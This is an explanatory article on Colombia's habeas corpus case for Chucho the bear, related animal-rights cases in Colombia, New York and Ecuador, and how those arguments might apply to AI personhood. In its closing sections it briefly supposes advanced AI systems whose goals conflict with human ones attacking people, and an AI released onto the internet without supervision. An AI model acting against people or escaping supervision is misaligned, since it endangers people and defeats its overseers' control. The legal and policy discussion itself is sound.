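Fajardo supported her argument with the 1772 case of James Somerset, an enslaved African man held on a ship in the Thames and bound for sale in Jamaica. Lord Mansfield, an English judge, freed him through habeas corpus even though the slave trade was still legal in the British Empire. Without equating animals with enslaved people, Fajardo used the case to show that habeas corpus could help someone whom the law did not yet fully recognise as a holder of rights, and that fears about the consequences were no reason to refuse it.

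The case supports her on the first point, but Mansfield's reasoning makes it an awkward precedent for Chucho. He held that only positive law, meaning law the state has expressly laid down, could justify slavery, and he found no such law in England. Colombian law, however, expressly permits zoos, and Corpocaldas had authorised the transfer. Chucho would also have needed human care anywhere, whereas Somerset could live freely once released.

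Fajardo would have upheld Tolosa's decision as reasonable on the evidence he had, but she would not have sent Chucho straight back to Río Blanco. Her draft would have created a technical committee to study Chucho's behaviour and decide whether he should move or stay, and what the zoo should improve if he stayed. It would also have told the environment ministry to review its policy on Andean bears, so that nobody repeated the mistakes that led to his captivity.

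Fajardo argued that the Court should have ordered checks on Chucho's conditions even if it rejected habeas corpus. This is her most persuasive criticism, because Corpocaldas had told the Court that the enclosure was too small. Fundazoo had brought the tutela to protect its own right to due process, and such orders would have gone beyond that claim, but Fajardo thought the Court's powers in tutela cases were flexible enough to allow them.

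### The other separate votes

Justice Alberto Rojas Ríos dissented in part. He agreed that habeas corpus was the wrong procedure but argued that animals can be legal persons with basic rights, including freedom from hunger, fear and injury. He thought the Court could have recognised some of those rights and protected them through the tutela itself. This would have departed from judgment T-095 of 2016, which had ruled out the tutela for animals.

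Five more justices attached explanations of vote, which Colombian judges use to add to or qualify the reasoning behind a result they accept. They were Antonio José Lizarazo Ocampo, Gloria Stella Ortiz Delgado, Cristina Pardo Schlesinger, José Fernando Reyes Cuartas and Alejandro Linares Cantillo. When the Court announced its decision, the first four said theirs would address its grounds, while Linares reserved the right to comment on parts of the reasoning. Eight of the nine justices therefore accepted that habeas corpus was the wrong procedure, but only Guerrero and Carlos Bernal Pulido signed the judgment without a separate vote.

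### Chucho after the rulings

The Labour Chamber annulled the 2017 order before the 30 days for arranging a transfer had run out. A working group that the authorities had set up to carry out the order met twice and found Chucho apparently in good health. Chucho, by then aged between 22 and 24, was still in Barranquilla when the Constitutional Court ruled in January 2020. The Court let Fundazoo keep him there and did not require a larger enclosure. Fundazoo already had to send Corpocaldas a yearly report on the bear, and the Court added no supervision of its own.

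## How is the case used in arguments about other animals and AI systems?

Gómez filed another habeas corpus petition in August 2019, this time for Remedios, a young spectacled bear in a Medellín zoo. The Constitutional Court was still considering Chucho's case. Courts also considered habeas corpus petitions for an elephant in New York and a monkey in Ecuador. Lawyers and judges cited Chucho's case on both sides of these disputes, though some relied on an order that was no longer in force or on a press release.

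### Remedios

Remedios was born in the wild near the town of the same name in the department of Antioquia. According to the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AHL3540-2019* (2019), a local family handed the cub to Corantioquia, the regional environmental authority, in December 2017, when he was about two months old. Corantioquia sent him to the Santa Fe Zoo, where keepers at first wore a bear costume to limit his contact with people.

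Gómez wanted Corantioquia to rehabilitate the bear and return him to the wild, preferably to the place he came from. This avoided one objection to Chucho's petition, which had sought to move him from one enclosure to another. Corantioquia replied that living with the family had left the cub tame and stressed, and that a bear who could not find food or recognise predators would suffer if released. Deciding who was right would have required expert evidence.

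Judge Fernando Castillo Cadena of the Labour Chamber did not reach that question. Deciding the appeal alone, as Tolosa had done in 2017, he quoted at length from his chamber's ruling against the 2017 order and held that habeas corpus protects only human beings. A judge in Medellín had denied the petition, and Castillo replaced the denial with a rejection because he thought the court should never have processed the petition. He recommended popular actions or preventive seizure by the police instead.

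Castillo also quoted judgment C-041 of 2017, which Tolosa had relied on, but chose a different passage. In it, the Constitutional Court said that animals are not identical to humans and need not be. That passage does not settle the matter, because Tolosa had also argued that animals should have different rights from humans.

Because Gómez was asking for actual release, Castillo's refusal rested entirely on the bear's species. Five months later, in SU-016/20, the Constitutional Court reasoned mostly that habeas corpus was an unsuitable procedure.

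### Happy

Happy is an Asian elephant who has been in captivity since she was about a year old and has spent most of her life at the Bronx Zoo. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project filed for habeas corpus on her behalf, seeking her transfer to a sanctuary. The group did not claim that the zoo was breaking any law on elephant care. After losing in the lower courts, it asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, to take the case.

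That court gives priority to questions that are novel or of public importance, and the organisation's lawyers used Chucho's case as evidence that their question was both. In *Motion for Permission to Appeal*, Stein and Wise (2021) described the 2017 order in the main text and disclosed in a footnote that the Constitutional Court had ruled the other way by seven votes to two. The passage they quoted from Tolosa was about protecting the environment for human survival, which has little bearing on an elephant in New York. The order could still serve their purpose without being good law, because it showed that senior judges elsewhere had thought the question worth deciding. *Animal Personhood* (2022), a paper on this kind of litigation, applies a similar standard and counts Chucho's case as a success because it reached a high court and drew publicity.

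When the full text of SU-016/20 appeared in March 2021, Stein (2021) sent it to the New York court. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *NhRP Commends Dissenting Opinion in Colombian Nonhuman Rights Case* presented Justice Fajardo's dissent as further proof that Happy's case mattered worldwide. The apparent agreement between countries is partly the work of one organisation, because Fajardo had cited the Project's American cases, including Happy's, and its president, Steven Wise, had addressed the Colombian court at the 2019 hearing. The article also stated that the Constitutional Court had "denied legal personhood" to Chucho, but the Court had left that question open.

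The New York Court of Appeals agreed to hear the appeal on behalf of Happy the elephant, *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, and rejected it on 14 June 2022 by five votes to two. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore did not discuss Chucho in the main text of her majority opinion, but some of her reasons resemble those of the Constitutional Court. She wrote that the zoo was holding Happy lawfully and that the most the elephant could gain was a transfer to another form of confinement.

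DiFiore, however, went further than the Colombian judges. She held that Happy was not a "person" with a right to liberty. Humans have this right because they are human, she reasoned, and an animal's intelligence or capacity for emotion does not give it the same right. She also warned that extending the right to animals could disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and said courts would have no clear way to decide which species qualified or who could sue for them. She thought the legislature should decide whether to make such a change.

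Judge Rowan Wilson, one of the two dissenters, cited the 2017 order in a footnote listing foreign decisions that had given animals rights. He did not mention there that the order had been annulled almost five years earlier. The citation shows that a judge once granted habeas corpus to an animal, but it is poor evidence that Colombian law gives animals rights.

Wilson argued mainly from the history of habeas corpus in England and the United States, where judges had used it to free enslaved people and to protect wives and children. The cases about children are the most relevant to Chucho, because a judge who removed a child from an abusive father placed the child with another guardian. These cases answer the objection that a transfer can never count as relief, at least in countries that follow English common law. They help less in Colombia, where the habeas corpus statute provides only for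 release.

In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court also refused habeas corpus to animals, in a case about five elephants at Cheyenne Mountain Zoo.

### Estrellita

Both sides of a case in Ecuador drew on SU-016/20. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey who had lived for 18 years in a private home, although the law there forbids keeping wild animals as pets. The authorities seized her in 2019 and took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. Two months after her death, the woman who had kept her filed for habeas corpus to get her back.

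The Constitutional Court of Ecuador's *Final Judgement No. 253-20-JH/22* (2022) records that a provincial court rejected the woman's appeal in June 2020. She had cited the order in favour of Chucho. The provincial judges replied that Tolosa had sent the bear to a reserve, not to live with people, and that the Colombian Constitutional Court had since refused the writ. They quoted the Colombian court's statement that liberty is a right that "cannot be predicated of animals".

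Those words match the headline of the Colombian court's press release. The full judgment, SU-016/20, is narrower, but it did not appear until nine months after the provincial court ruled, so the Ecuadorian judges could read only the broader version. The late publication probably did not change the outcome, since Estrellita was already dead.

Ecuador's Constitutional Court then selected the case to set a binding precedent, and in January 2022 it used SU-016/20 to support the opposite side. It quoted the Colombian court's view that the law protects animals as sentient individuals as well as for what they contribute to an ecosystem. It then went further than the Colombian court and held that wild animals are subjects of rights.

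The Ecuadorian judges relied on their country's 2008 constitution, which gives rights to nature itself. They reasoned that an individual animal is the basic unit of an ecosystem and so comes under those rights. Colombia's constitution has no equivalent article, so the Ecuadorian ruling is a weaker guide to what a Colombian court should decide.

The rights are also more limited than the headline suggests. *Ecuador's Constitutional Court Rules Wild Animals Are Subjects of Legal Rights*, by Pallotta, reports that the ruling's protections for wild animals include the right not to be captured or kept and the right to behave according to their instincts. But the court allowed for what it called legitimate interactions, and compared people who eat meat to predators taking prey. Like Tolosa, the court recognised rights for animals while assuring readers that most human uses of them could continue.

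The court found this petition inadmissible because it sought the recovery of a dead body. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *253-20-JH/22 The case of Estrellita*, it also held that habeas corpus could be appropriate for animals in other circumstances. It ordered officials to draft a law on animal rights, an order closer to what Fajardo had wanted her colleagues to do than to what they did.

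### Rivers with rights

Meanwhile, Colombian courts recognised parts of nature as subjects of rights, although Colombia's constitution has no article like Ecuador's. In judgment T-622 of 2016, the Constitutional Court gave that status to the Atrato River, which mining had badly polluted, and ordered the state and the communities along the river to appoint guardians. In April 2018, the Supreme Court's Civil Chamber did the same for the Colombian Amazon after 25 children and young people sued over deforestation. Tolosa drafted that judgment, this time with the support of his chamber.

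The philosopher Paula Casal objected that a river basin now has rights while the animals living in it do not. If rights exist to protect someone's interests, this is backwards, because an otter, unlike the river, can suffer when the water is poisoned.

One explanation for the difference is procedural. The river and forest cases both reached the courts as tutelas, brought by or for people who said environmental damage violated their own fundamental rights. The courts could protect those people and then recognise the river or forest as well. No human had a comparable stake in where Chucho lived, and the Constitutional Court had ruled out a tutela based on the animal's own rights.

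The rights of a river also serve a different purpose. They give guardians a legal basis for protecting a whole ecosystem, and they still allow people to fish in it, whereas Chucho needed protection as an individual. So the courts did not contradict themselves by protecting a river and refusing to free a bear. But Casal's objection does weaken the argument that animals cannot have rights because they lack reason or cannot take on duties, since Colombian judges gave rights to a river, which can neither reason nor take on duties.

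### Laws and proposals on AI personhood

The same question arises for AI systems, since companies and rivers show that a legal person need not be human or even alive. However, Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 with a similar list that includes AI, animals, land and bodies of water. A court in either state would therefore have difficulty extending personhood from a bear to a computer program.

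In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for paying for the damage they cause. But by 2020 it was asking for legislation based on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued against electronic personhood in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accepted that the law could create such persons, but warned that people might use them to avoid liability. A company could leave an AI system legally responsible for an injury, and the victim might find that the system had no money and that nobody could meaningfully punish it.

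*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Salib and Goldstein, proposes letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for certain harms. An AI system whose goals conflict with ours would then have something to gain from trading with people and something to lose from attacking them. This argument is about human safety, so it does not depend on whether the systems can feel anything.

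### Which arguments would carry over to AI?

Chucho's case was about an animal, so it applies to AI systems only by analogy, not as precedent. Some of its arguments transfer more easily than others.

Tolosa's comparison with companies is the easiest to apply to AI systems, because it involves no claim about consciousness. If a lifeless legal fiction can hold rights, then being artificial does not disqualify an AI system. DiFiore answered the comparison by saying that humans act through companies, and that companies take on duties in exchange for rights. The point about duties is less of an obstacle for an AI system than for an elephant. A legislature could require the system to hold insurance or keep funds to pay its debts, and the system might follow rules that no elephant could understand. The point about human action is harder to get around if the system acts in ways that no person chose.

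The comparison with companies does not support a right to liberty. In the Remedios case, Castillo repeated his chamber's point that companies are legal persons and still cannot use habeas corpus. DiFiore made the same point, reasoning that nobody can hold a company in custody. The comparison could at most support a right for AI systems to own property or make contracts. To argue for a right to freedom, Tolosa also had to rely on the bear's capacity to suffer. That argument would not cover an AI system that feels nothing, which would be in the same position as a company.

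The argument from sentience applies to an AI system only if that system is sentient. For bears, Colombian judges could start from a law that recognises animals as sentient and from the similarity between bears' bodies and ours, but neither is available for AI. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence of sentience, because it has learned from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings.

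Some of the arguments for Happy relied more on intelligence than on suffering, and these would extend more easily to AI systems. Joyce Poole, an elephant researcher whose evidence Judge Jenny Rivera quoted in the second New York dissent, defined autonomy as behaviour directed by an internal cognitive process that nobody can observe, rather than by reflex. The trial judge had also listed Happy's abilities, such as solving problems, planning and understanding what others know. An AI agent that plans and carries out a long task might meet a good part of that description without having any experiences. Rivera's argument went beyond these abilities, since she also described Happy as a being who feels and is harmed by captivity. Anyone who wants to include elephants but exclude unfeeling software has to keep the requirement that the being can feel. DiFiore's rule excludes both because it depends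 only on being human.

The ecological argument does not apply to AI systems, because software does not spread seeds or belong to a food web, and harming it does not endanger a forest. An AI system would therefore have no rights under the reasoning Ecuador's court used for Estrellita, even though the court accepted that many subjects of law, such as companies and the state, are not human.

The Constitutional Court's objection about procedure would be even more serious for AI. A judge could see where Chucho was and measure his enclosure, but it is unclear what would count as detaining software. The owner might keep its files private, cut off its internet access or make it work on tasks it would refuse if it could. Any of these might be a restriction, but they are also ordinary ways to run a computer program. Switching the program off is a different case, since the owner can often restart it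 later from the same files.

It is also unclear what release would mean for an AI system. Copying its files to another server would leave the original in place, and a court would have to decide whether one system or two had been freed. Connecting the system to the internet without supervision might be closer to release, but it could put people at risk. A similar problem arose with Happy the elephant. Everyone agreed that she could not be let loose in the Bronx, so her lawyers asked for her to be moved to a sanctuary. A judge worried about a dangerous AI system would probably also look for a supervised setting, and would then face the objection that this was only a transfer. Deciding whether the new setting was better for the system would require expert evidence, and the experts would first have to agree on whether anything could be good or bad for it.

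It is also unclear who would speak for an AI system. Colombian law let Gómez act for a bear he had not cared for, and the New York trial court accepted that the Nonhuman Rights Project could bring Happy's case. These cases also show the risks of a self-appointed representative. Gómez at first described Remedios as female, and he said people had tried to send the bear to zoos in the United States, which the zoo denied. Estrellita's former keeper wanted the monkey back in her home, and filed after the animal had died. Someone attached to a chatbot could be in much the same position as that keeper.

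Unlike a bear, an AI system can answer questions, but its answers may not show what it wants, because its developer has trained it to answer in certain ways. Two copies of the same system might also give different answers to differently worded questions. The developer is the party the system would most likely be complaining about, so letting the developer represent it would create a conflict of interest. The guardians of the Atrato River offer a better model, since the court's order included the communities along the river as well as the state. Independent guardians for an AI system would still need some way to find out whether it wants anything and, if so, what.
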